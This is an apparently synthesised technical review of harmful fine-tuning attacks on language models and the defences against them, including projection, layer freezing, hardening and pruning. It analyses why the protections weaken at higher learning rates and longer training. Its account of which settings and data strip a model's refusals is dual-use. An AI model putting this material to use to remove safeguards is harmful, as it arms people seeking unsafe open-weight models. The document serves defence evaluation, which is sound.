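# How learning rate and training length decide whether safety-preserving fine-tuning appears to work

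## Background: fine-tuning, its settings and the defences under test

Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods train a language model further without losing its refusals of harmful requests. Researchers have published more than twenty such methods since 2023. They usually test one by fine-tuning a protected model with fixed training settings and then counting how many harmful requests it answers. The results can depend heavily on those settings. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to choose a learning rate and a training length, and *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) reported that four published defences weakened when either was increased.

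### Aligned models and what fine-tuning changes

Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Alignment training then adjusts the base model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using example conversations and human judgements about which answers are better. The resulting aligned model follows instructions and declines requests for help with, say, a violent crime. Meta published both the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Several defences use the difference between the weights of a base model and its aligned version to estimate what alignment training changed.

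Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on data chosen for one purpose, such as a company's support transcripts or a set of maths problems. It changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals, and the ordinary training objective has no term for preserving those refusals.

In harmful fine-tuning, the data contains harmful requests with helpful answers, added deliberately or by accident. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on film reviews mixed with only 5% harmful data, and its harmful score rose by over 15%. Benign fine-tuning, on ordinary task data, can also weaken refusal. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless conversations, and the share of malicious questions it answered rose from about 6% to 44%. However, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in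 *Vaccine*, saw no comparable breakdown from clean data on the three datasets they tried.

### The settings of a run

Training consists of many small corrections. The program takes a batch of examples (the batch size is how many) and computes the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the target answers. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction of change that would lower the loss, and updates all the trainable weights once. One such update is an optimizer step. In its simplest form the rule is

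w_new = w_old − η · g

where g is the gradient and η the learning rate, the factor that scales each change. Most defence papers use AdamW, an optimizer that first divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so that η roughly sets how far a weight can move in one step. Typical values lie between 0.00001 and 0.0001, which papers write as 1e-5 and 1e-4. Raising the learning rate or adding steps lets the weights travel further from where they began.

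An epoch is one full pass through the fine-tuning data. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained on 9,000 examples with a batch size of 8, which gives 9,000 / 8 = 1,125 steps per epoch and 3,375 over three epochs. Their program processed four examples at a time and accumulated gradients over two of these groups before each update, so using four as the batch size would double the step count.

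The same number of epochs can mean very different training budgets, or amounts of fine-tuning, depending on the size of the dataset. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs at batch size 5 on each of their datasets. That comes to 100 steps on the dataset of 100 harmful examples and roughly 50,000 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with about 50,000 examples.

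The learning rate also changes during a run, following a plan called the schedule. Many runs begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak, because large early updates can make training unstable. Under a cosine schedule, the rate then falls towards zero along half a cosine wave. Zloczower and colleagues used 337 warmup steps, about a tenth of the run, so the learning rate they report is the peak. This makes intermediate results harder to interpret, because a copy of their model saved at step 225 has never trained at the full rate. A run planned for 225 steps would fit both the warmup and the decay into those steps, and could well produce a different model.

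Most of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. A square matrix of 4,096 rows, the size found in Llama-2-7B, holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it trains about 65,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged until the first real update. Ranks in the defence papers run from 8 to 256. The learning rate acts on A and B, and their product (usually times another constant) is what alters the model, so the same learning rate does not mean the same amount of change under LoRA as under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights directly.

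### The families of defence

**Freezing safety layers.** A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Li, Yao and colleagues compared the internal vectors that ordinary and malicious questions produce at each layer, and found that the two sets of vectors begin to separate in the middle of the stack. To set the boundaries of these "safety layers" in Llama-2-7b-chat, they scaled up the weights of candidate ranges by 15% and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model then refused. Scaling layers 6 to 14 produced the most refusals, so they chose that range. Their method, SPPFT (Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning), freezes the safety layers and trains the rest.

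**Projecting or constraining updates.** These methods restrict the direction in which fine-tuning can change the weights. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get an alignment matrix V. After training, they replace the LoRA update ΔW with CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ (or a faster approximation) projects onto the directions in V. They do this only in layers where the original and projected updates differ by more than a set threshold. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weight difference during training, adding to the task loss a penalty λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖² on the part of the update outside the alignment direction. *CSULoRA* (2026) is a milder form of projection that gradually shrinks the outside part.

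*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) needs no base model. It runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the aligned model, collects the main directions U of each layer's output, and places a fixed matrix I − UUᵀ after the adapter so that the adapter cannot change the output along those directions. Papers use the term "safety subspace" for this method as well as for Safe LoRA and AsFT, but the operations are nearly opposite. Safe LoRA and AsFT keep the part of an update that lies inside their subspace, while SaLoRA removes the part that lies inside its own. Test results for one approach may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

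**Staying near the aligned model.** Lisa alternates between K₁ steps on safety examples and K₂ steps on the user's data. In each phase it adds a term (ρ/2)‖w − w_prev‖² that penalises distance from the weights at the last switch. Because that reference point moves with every switch, the term limits drift only within a phase, and Lisa relies on the safety examples to limit drift over the whole run. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced LDIFS in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. It penalises the distance between the internal features of the original and the fine-tuned model. They built it to stop image-recognition models from forgetting concepts, and safety researchers later adopted it as a baseline.

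**Hardening.** A hardening defence changes the model before any user data arrives. During alignment training, Vaccine finds the perturbation of the model's hidden vectors, up to a size ρ, that most damages its safe answers, and trains the model to give those answers in spite of it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed RepNoise, which minimises

ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

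The first term keeps the loss on harmless text low. Minimising the second pushes the internal representation of harmful text towards random noise, and the minus sign on the third makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates one harmful training step during alignment and penalises the resulting fall in harmful loss. TAR, the method of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates attacks of several steps and trains the model to resist at points along the way. Vaccine's ρ, Booster's single step and the length of TAR's simulated attacks all set in advance the strength of attack the defender prepares for.

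**Repair after training.** Antidote prunes the model after fine-tuning, so that its procedure does not depend on the learning rate or the number of epochs. It scores each weight by its size times the strength of the input that reaches it while the model processes harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring 20% of weights to zero by default. Safe LoRA also acts after training, but it uses a projection instead of pruning.

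### Who chooses the settings

In fine-tuning as a service, customers upload data, and a provider such as OpenAI runs the job and serves the finished model. The provider can cap the learning rate and the number of epochs. It can also freeze layers, add penalty terms, mix in safety examples or prune the result, so it can use every family of defence. A defence that works only at small training budgets may still be useful here if the model can learn customers' tasks within the cap. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, since some tasks need a larger learning rate or a longer run to reach good accuracy. A fair test for this case covers the whole range of settings the provider would allow.

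Anyone who downloads open weights controls the data, objective, optimizer, schedule and number of steps, and the developer cannot intervene after release. A well-meaning company may use SPPFT or Safe LoRA on its own copy, but someone who wants a harmful model will leave them out. The only defence against that person is hardening, which builds protection into the weights before release. Vaccine was designed for fine-tuning services, but a developer can apply the same training before publishing a model.

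For open-weight models, Rosati and colleagues define resistance as the smallest number of training steps after which a harmfulness measure g exceeds a threshold φ. A defence is viable if that number exceeds the attacker's training budget. A report that a model stayed safe for 1,000 steps therefore gives a lower bound on its resistance under one recipe, but does not show whether the model would still be safe at step 5,000. Rosati and colleagues also require trainability, meaning that the defended model must still learn harmless tasks about as well, and in about as many steps, as the undefended one. Without this condition, a model that could not be fine-tuned for any task would count as perfectly defended.

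### Harmfulness rate and task accuracy

Researchers measure a harmfulness rate by giving the fine-tuned model a fixed set of harmful requests and having a judge score the answers. Judges differ a good deal, so a figure of 20% from one is not equivalent to 20% from another. Hsu and colleagues report, among other measures, an attack success rate that counts every answer with no phrase from a list of refusals. Antidote uses a moderation model to flag unsafe answers to 1,000 requests. Zloczower and colleagues report the average score from StrongREJECT, a judge model that rates each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to the person making the harmful request.

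Task accuracy is the share of held-out test items from the fine-tuning task that the model gets right. When the training data is entirely harmful, there is no ordinary task to score, so Zloczower and colleagues instead measure general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks. Accuracy cannot replace a safety measurement. Huang, Hu and Liu found that accuracy hardly changed as they raised the share of harmful data, so a provider who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed anything wrong.

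A harmfulness score is not enough by itself either, because a model that has learned nothing also looks safe. At a learning rate of zero, the weights don't change, the model refuses exactly as before, and any defence passes. A very low rate, a handful of steps, or a penalty strong enough to block all learning has nearly the same effect. Antidote reports a case of this kind, in which a model fine-tuned on only 100 examples with the Lisa defence had a harmful score of 52.8, against 65.5 for a control fine-tuned with identical settings but no defence. But its task accuracy was 26.7%, against 92.2% for the control. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right, so the model had probably not even learned to answer in the expected form. Lisa also trains on safety examples, so some of its lower score may be real protection, but we can't separate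 the two effects from these numbers.

Judges can also give the wrong score to a model that training has wrecked. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then also answered safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a widely used judge model, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would make the same mistake, but one that scores usefulness should rate them as harmless.

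Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing training settings by task accuracy, as practitioners do, and only then comparing safety. In a matched-accuracy comparison of two defences, both run at settings where they learn the task equally well. If one needs a higher learning rate or more epochs to reach the same accuracy, its harmfulness rate should be measured at those settings.

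## Theory: why a protection valid near the starting weights weakens with distance

Most of the defences described so far protect a model near the weights it has when fine-tuning begins. Vaccine prepares the model for perturbations up to a chosen size, and the projection methods use directions measured on the aligned model. How long this protection lasts depends partly on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the learning rate and number of steps set an upper limit on that distance.

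### How far the weights can move

Write one optimizer step as w_t = w_(t−1) − η_t · u_t, where η_t is the learning rate at step t and u_t is the change that the optimizer proposes. For plain gradient descent, u_t is the gradient. A path is never shorter than the straight line between its two ends, so after T steps

‖w_T − w_0‖ ≤ Σ η_t ‖u_t‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and the sum runs over all the steps.

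Adam gives this limit a simple form. For each weight, u_t is a running average of the gradient divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, the ratio is close to 1. If the gradient fluctuates, the ratio is smaller. It can briefly exceed 1 when a large gradient follows many small ones, but as a rule a weight moves by at most about the learning rate per step. No weight is therefore likely to end up much further from its starting value than the sum of the learning rates over the run. (AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which this calculation ignores.)

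Zloczower and colleagues used a schedule of 3,375 steps, with 337 steps of linear warmup followed by 3,038 of cosine decay. The learning rate averages half its peak in both phases, so the rates over all steps sum to 3,375 / 2 ≈ 1,688 times the peak. That sum is about 0.17 at a peak of 1e-4, 0.05 at 3e-5 and 0.017 at 1e-5.

The limit also depends on the schedule. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate slowly at first, so by the end of the first epoch this run has used 54% of its summed learning rate, or about 914 times the peak. A run planned to last one epoch, with the same share of warmup, would total only about 563 times the peak. Two models trained for one epoch at the same peak rate can therefore have quite different limits.

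A weight reaches the limit only if every update pushes it the same way. If the sign of each update were random, the weight would typically end up about 35 times the peak learning rate away from its starting value. At a peak of 1e-4, that distance is 0.0035, nearly fifty times smaller than the limit. Real training falls somewhere between these cases. Doubling the learning rate doubles both distances, but doubling the number of steps doubles the limit and multiplies the random-sign distance by only √2. Training for longer therefore does not always move the weights as far as raising the learning rate would.

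With LoRA, the limit applies to the entries of A and B, not to their product. Early in the run, the product grows in proportion to B. Once A has also moved appreciably, the changes in A and B multiply, and the effective weight change can grow more than proportionally with the learning rate.

### Why protecting directions is a local guarantee

Let L(w) be the safety loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the refusals it ought to give. If fine-tuning displaces the weights by d, then

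L(w_0 + d) = L(w_0) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss at the starting weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. A defence that permits only updates with g·d = 0 removes the first-order effect on safety, but it leaves the second-order term in place. For a movement of length s in a fixed direction v, that term is

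½ s² · vᵀHv

so it grows with the square of the distance. Tripling a consistent movement multiplies it by nine, and a movement ten times as long multiplies it by a hundred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run at a peak of 1e-5 adds 0.01 to the safety loss, too little for anyone to notice. The same direction of travel would add 0.09 at 3e-5 and 1.0 at 1e-4. Someone who tested the defence only at the lowest rate would think it almost perfect.

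This example illustrates the mechanism, but it can fail in several ways. Training may not keep to one direction. If extra steps mostly cancel each other, tripling their number multiplies the distance by √3 and the added loss by three. The curvature vᵀHv may be close to zero, so that the second-order term adds almost no loss. At larger distances the higher-order terms outweigh the second-order term, and a harmfulness rate can't exceed 100%. A defence may also estimate g badly, leaving a first-order effect that grows in proportion to distance and appears sooner.

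Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach the same quadratic form in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* by assuming that the aligned model is already optimal at the safe behaviour, so g is zero in every direction. They also assume that a few directions carry nearly all of the sensitivity. In a model with billions of weights, a random update would barely move the weights along those directions, and the expected damage from a step of fixed length falls in inverse proportion to the number of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning is often unsafe in practice, although this reasoning implies that it should be safe.

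Their explanation is that the direction of training changes as the weights move. Let g_task and H_task be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. Following the gradient for a short time t displaces the weights by approximately

−t · g_task + ½ t² · H_task g_task

Let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace. If the task gradient starts out orthogonal to that subspace, P removes the first term. The second term remains whenever H_task turns the path towards the subspace. The model then drifts into the subspace by an amount proportional to γt², where γ measures how strongly the path turns. Since the damage grows with the square of the drift, it is proportional to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the curvature of the safety loss in the subspace. For plain gradient descent, t corresponds to the summed learning rate, so tripling the sum would multiply the damage by 81.

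Springer and colleagues say the loss of alignment is structurally inevitable under their conditions. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because those conditions include a nonzero γ, and some tasks may have very little turning. The result also covers only early training, and it assumes a continuous version of gradient descent instead of AdamW. They conclude that projection methods deal only with the initial state of a changing problem. This seems right for a method that checks gradients once, at the start. However, SaLoRA's fixed matrix blocks the same output directions at every step, so the adapter cannot turn back into them. Its more likely weakness is that it chose those directions from about 300 prompts at the original weights, and the important directions may change as the rest of the model does.

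### What freezing layers leaves free

Freezing a layer fixes its weights, but its output still depends on what earlier layers pass to it, and the effect of that output depends on later layers. For example, a model might have three layers that each multiply a signal by one number, and refuse when the result exceeds 1. A harmful request enters as 1 and the layers multiply it by 1, 2 and 1, so the result is 2 and the model refuses. If the middle layer is then frozen at 2 and training lowers each of the outer numbers to 0.7, the result is 0.98 and the model no longer refuses, even though the frozen layer has not changed.

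SPPFT leaves 23 of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b-chat trainable. Freezing the other nine reduces the number of weights that can move, but it doesn't limit how far the remaining weights can move or stop the trainable layers from learning to bypass the frozen ones. Controlled experiments have examined whether the damage shifts to the trainable layers.

Evidence from jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, makes the concern plausible. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied small models trained on an artificial language and ran similar checks on Llama models. They found that safety training only minimally changes the weights of the MLP layers, the parts of the network that transform each token's vector separately. These changes separate unsafe inputs from safe ones by sending the unsafe inputs into directions that the weight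 matrix maps to zero. A jailbreak prompt produces internal vectors that resemble those of a safe prompt, so it doesn't trigger the mechanism, even though the mechanism is intact. If the early layers are trainable, fine-tuning could in principle make every harmful request produce vectors like these, though Jain and colleagues did not test this.

### Safety basins

The expansion above describes what happens very close to the starting weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured what happens further out by adding random noise of increasing size to the weights of four chat models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. They scaled the noise to each layer, so that a perturbation of 0.5 was half as long as the layer's own vector of weights. At each distance, they measured the share of 80 harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase.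 This share hardly changed near the original weights, but beyond a certain distance it rose abruptly, almost in a single step. They called the flat region a safety basin.

A flat region with a steep edge is compatible with smooth quadratic growth because the harmfulness rate counts whole answers, and in these tests the model always produced its most likely next word. A refusal can become much less likely before the model stops giving it. A defence tested at a small training budget could therefore score well while its model is already close to the edge.

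Random noise is a poor stand-in for training, however. Peng and colleagues point out that a random direction is almost orthogonal to the path that fine-tuning takes. So they also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and plotted the saved copies along the line from the first model to the last. Each epoch moved the model further from its starting weights, and it ended outside the basin.

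Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared directions more systematically in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. Along random directions they found basins for mathematics and coding as well as for safety, whereas Peng and colleagues had reported that general capability declines gradually from the centre. The two groups scaled their noise differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Along the most damaging direction Chen and colleagues could find, there was no basin, and the models lost every measured capability at the smallest distance plotted. Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction produced by one epoch of training on Alpaca had a narrower basin than random directions did, and along the direction produced by ten steps on harmful data, the model lost its capabilities rapidly.

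They also proved a bound. Let p be the model's safety score, from 0 to 1, averaged over random noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a total distance D in any direction at all, the averaged score is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they found p of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With these values the guaranteed score falls to one half when D is about 0.0038. Random noise of that σ across some seven billion weights has a total length of about 250, so the model tolerates random movement roughly 65,000 times as long as the movement for which the bound protects it in the worst direction. A single Adam step on all the weights at a rate of 1e-5 could cover a distance of about 0.8. The bound, which Chen and colleagues themselves call loose, therefore gives almost no information about an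 ordinary fine-tuning run. Strictly, it also applies only to a model that has noise added to its weights when people use it.

A larger basin would extend the guarantee in proportion. Chen and colleagues report that training with noisy weights can make a basin about five times larger. Their evidence comes from a model with half a billion weights, and the version trained with noise still performed worse than the version trained without it. Raising the learning rate fivefold would cancel even a fivefold gain if the weights kept moving the same way.

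### Direction matters as well as distance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give good reasons to think that distance from the starting weights does not destroy safety by itself, however long the training run. They built a "danger direction" by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers and taking the difference from its original weights, and a "safety direction" by training it to prefer safe answers. Moving the original weights further along the danger direction made the model less safe, while moving them further along the safety direction made it safer.

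They then tracked harmless fine-tuning along these directions. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, for ten epochs at a learning rate of 5e-6, it moved steadily along the danger direction and barely at all along the safety direction. As the danger component rose from 0 to 6, a safety score from a reward model (higher is safer) fell only from about 5 to 4. Most of the drop came later, when the drift slowed and the score fell below 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a similar two-phase pattern, as one would expect of a model leaving a basin, but the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly during training on Alpaca.

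Their runs on different amounts of Alpaca data also show how loose the distance limit can be. At ten epochs and a batch size of 8, training takes 3,750 steps on 3,000 examples and 62,500 steps on 50,000. Nearly 17 times as many steps moved Qwen3-8B only about 1.5 times as far along the danger direction, from roughly 8 to 12. The final safety score was 3.8 after the shorter run and −0.3 after the longer one. If both runs began near 5, as the Dolly run did, the score fell more than four times as far in the longer run, whereas quadratic growth would have predicted 2.25 times. The exact ratio means little because these are two runs on different data, but the damage clearly grew faster than the drift.

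A stronger test of direction keeps the amount of training fixed. Wang and colleagues scored each training example by how much more its gradient step points towards danger than towards safety. They then fine-tuned separate models, each on 1,000 examples from a different part of the ranking, for the same number of epochs. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the harmfulness rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3, was 71% for the highest-scoring group and 2.6% for the lowest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rates were 80% and 4.7%. Because the settings were identical, every run had the same limit on distance, so the difference must come from the data, though some groups may have moved the weights further than others within that limit.

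Peng and colleagues found a comparable result when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat. Training on 100 harmful examples for five epochs gave a harmfulness rate of 95% on 520 requests. When they doubled the data by adding 100 safe examples and doubled the number of epochs to ten, the rate was 0.2% and the model stayed inside the basin.

Wang and colleagues made the danger direction by training on example answers, as in the harmless runs, but used a different procedure to make the safety direction. Some of the drift towards danger may therefore just be drift towards answering whatever the user asks. The fixed-budget comparison is less open to this objection because it measures the models' behaviour. In some longer runs on defended models, harmfulness also returned while the weights were still close to their starting point, which distance alone could not explain. The learning rate and number of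 steps limit how far a model can move, and the data and the shape of the loss determine how much harm a given distance does.

### Four ways of preparing for a finite attacker

Hardening defences are applied before anyone fine-tunes the model, and are meant to widen the safe region or make the region beyond it useless to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues reduced fifteen such methods to four templates, all of which begin with an alignment loss L_align, the sum of a safety loss and a capability loss L_c. L_h is the loss on harmful answers, which an attacker wants to lower, and D_h and D_c are sets of harmful and harmless examples.

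| Template | Objective minimised before release | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Causes a perturbation no larger than the set Δ allows |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h) | Has to work with the internal features present at release |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), with θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h) | Follows something like a short simulated attack |
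| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) | Cannot separate harmful learning from damage to ordinary ability |

Vaccine fits the robust-basin template, but it perturbs hidden vectors, so its ρ does not convert directly into a distance between weights. In RepNoise, the main example of information removal, the R_purge term pushes harmful representations towards noise. It acts on the representations the model has during the defence, but later training can build new ones.

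Booster, TAR and CTRAP are look-ahead methods. In Booster, SimAttack is a single harmful step, while the attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran took 3,375 steps. CTRAP trains the model so that one simulated harmful step would make it print an error message in ordinary conversation. The penalty R can thus favor either a model that still refuses after the simulated attack or one that no longer works.

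SEAM, a coupling method, trains the gradients on harmful and harmless data to point in opposite directions, so a step that lowers the loss on harmful data raises capability loss. SDD, also a coupling method, teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this habit will damage its ability to follow instructions. The earlier expansion of the safety loss also applies to SEAM. The gradients are opposed at the released weights, so the first small step has the intended effect, but both gradients change as the weights move, and nothing keeps them opposed after release.

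Zloczower and colleagues predict from this that resistance will weaken as an attack continues, and they tested the prediction in 72 runs. The prediction follows from what the objectives require, but it is not a theorem about trained models, because a model prepared for a small perturbation may happen to withstand a much larger one. The templates also don't all produce the same loss landscape. One possible mechanism is a flat region of harmful loss around the released model, but TAR's refusal objective, for instance, need not flatten harmful loss at all.

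### Resistance relative to a training budget

Since protection may run out, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) measures resistance by the number of training steps needed to push harmfulness past a threshold φ. Rosati and colleagues call protection that eventually fails weak resistance. Under strong resistance, harmfulness stays at or below φ after any number of steps. They propose setting φ to the harmfulness of the original safe model before any attack. They also consider a laxer standard, which requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they do not count this as a real defence.

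Another definition does not set a budget of training steps. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) calls a model immunized if a harmful task is harder to learn from the model's features than from the raw input, while other tasks do not become harder and the model keeps its original performance. The setting is much simpler than fine-tuning a chat model, since the attacker trains only a linear classifier on top of a fixed linear feature extractor.

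"Harder" here refers to the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss. When κ is large, the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and gradient descent may make slow progress along the flat ones. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, turn this into statements about steps. They assume a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent. If G_t is the gap between the harmful loss after t steps and its lowest possible value, then at a learning rate of one over the largest curvature

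G_t ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · G_0

With κ = 1,000, the gap must fall to 37% or less of its initial size after 1,000 steps, and to 3.4% or less after 3,375. Raising κ to 100,000 loosens the limit to 97% after 3,375 steps. For any finite κ, the limit still approaches zero as training continues. Under these assumptions, if a low enough harmful loss means harmful behaviour, strong resistance is impossible and a defender can only delay that behaviour.

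A high κ doesn't even guarantee the delay, because the actual loss can fall quickly while its upper limit falls slowly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also prove a lower limit on the gap. This limit weakens as the learning rate rises and as the squared size of the harmful gradients, summed over the training steps, grows. Their method is designed both to increase κ and to make those gradients small around the released weights.

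The delay proved for plain gradient descent could be much shorter with Adam, the optimizer that most fine-tuning uses. Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, so if a defence made every harmful gradient ten times smaller, an attacker training only on harmful data would take almost the same steps as before. The proof also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, which is not true of real language models.

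A defender therefore has to measure resistance over a range of settings. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* names the learning rate and the number of samples or epochs as the two dimensions of attack strength to vary first. It recommends using a large dataset and many epochs, and sweeping the learning rate from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin the model.

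## Sweeps by the authors of defences: one setting changed at a time

Several research teams have tested their own defences at more than one learning rate or training length, usually changing one setting at a time. The Antidote paper has the most useful of these sweeps because Huang and colleagues report task accuracy beside every harmful score, so readers can check whether a model that looks safe has learned anything.

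### Learning rates from 1e-7 to 1e-3

Huang and colleagues compared Antidote and four earlier defences with plain fine-tuning. They aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safe answers to harmful questions. They then fine-tuned it on another 5,000 examples, of which 4,000 came from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and 1,000 were harmful questions with harmful answers. Each run in the learning-rate sweep lasted 20 epochs. The batch size seems to have been 5 (the appendix mislabels the number), which would make 20,000 steps per run.

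The numbers below come from the 2024 preprint. Huang and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, with the same claim about learning rates and epochs in the abstract. They revised the preprint again that September, so individual figures may have changed. Each cell gives the harmful score, then GSM8K accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | 1e-7 | 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 1e-3 |
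|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| RepNoise | 52.5 / 4.8 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 / 1.8 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
| LDIFS | 53.2 / 4.0 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
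| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

A harmful score of 52.8 is high for an undefended model that has learned almost no maths. Most of it was probably there before fine-tuning began, since a model trained on 5,000 examples is much less cautious than Meta's chat version. The scores that matter therefore lie between about 50 and 80. Nearly all of the rise in the undefended model's harmful score happens between learning rates of 1e-7 and 1e-5. Above that, its harmful score and accuracy stay roughly level.

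Huang and colleagues conclude that a large learning rate defeats all four of the earlier defences. The results for Lisa and LDIFS support this. At 1e-5 they are 16 and 21 points safer than the undefended model, but at 1e-3 they are only 2.5 and 1.3 points safer. The evidence is weaker for Vaccine and RepNoise. RepNoise stays within about 2.5 points of the undefended model at every rate except 1e-3, where it is 4.3 points safer. Vaccine is 6.3 and 4.3 points safer at the two lowest rates, but it also learned less maths there. Neither defence gave much protection at any rate in this test, so a higher rate could not reduce that protection by much.

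Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to higher learning rates moving the model further from its aligned starting point. To check this, they ran the safety examples through the aligned model and each fine-tuned model and measured the distance between the models' internal vectors. For the four earlier defences, this distance grew with the learning rate and the number of epochs. It stayed small for Antidote, whose pruning step removed much of the drift caused by fine-tuning.

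### From one epoch to forty

A second sweep varied training length from 1 to 40 epochs on the same data. The learning rate was evidently 1e-4, because the results at 20 epochs match the 1e-4 column above, although one figure caption in the preprint gives 1e-5.

Without a defence, one epoch raised the harmful score to 76.5 and accuracy to 21.0%. Another 39 epochs added only 2.2 points to the harmful score and 3.6 to accuracy. Vaccine and RepNoise scored 75.8 and 76.3 after one epoch, the shortest length tested, so they had already failed by then. This sweep could not show whether they delayed the damage within the first epoch, but one starting at 50 or 100 steps might have.

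Lisa's results changed abruptly between five and ten epochs. After five, its harmful score was 54.8, against 78.9 without a defence, so on safety alone it would have looked excellent. But its accuracy was 4.5%, no better than after one epoch. By ten epochs, accuracy had jumped to 21.7% and the harmful score to 71.5. Most of the apparent protection disappeared while the model learned to do the maths.

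LDIFS did worse. Its accuracy rose only from 4.9% to 6.1% over the 40 epochs, while its harmful score rose from 56.7 to 72.4. The penalty kept the model from learning much maths but did not keep it from learning to answer harmful requests. One possible reason is that answering a harmful request is easier for the model than solving a maths problem, so it requires a much smaller change in the model's internal features.

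Antidote's harmful score was 61.5 after one epoch and between 63.6 and 66.8 afterwards. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is less susceptible to the length of training. It's weaker evidence than it seems, because the undefended model's harmful score barely changed over the same range either. The internal drift did keep growing with more epochs while Antidote's score did not grow with it, which gives their claim some support. In the learning-rate sweep, the undefended score rose by 27 points from 1e-7 to 1e-3, and Antidote's rose by 15, from 53.5 to 68.8. Antidote's pruning procedure takes no account of the learning rate, but its results clearly depend on it.

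### Comparing models that learned equally well

Readers usually read such a table down a column, comparing each defence with the undefended model at the same learning rate. This comparison favours any method that slows learning. A comparison at matched accuracy can use an undefended run from any column, or from the sweep over epochs.

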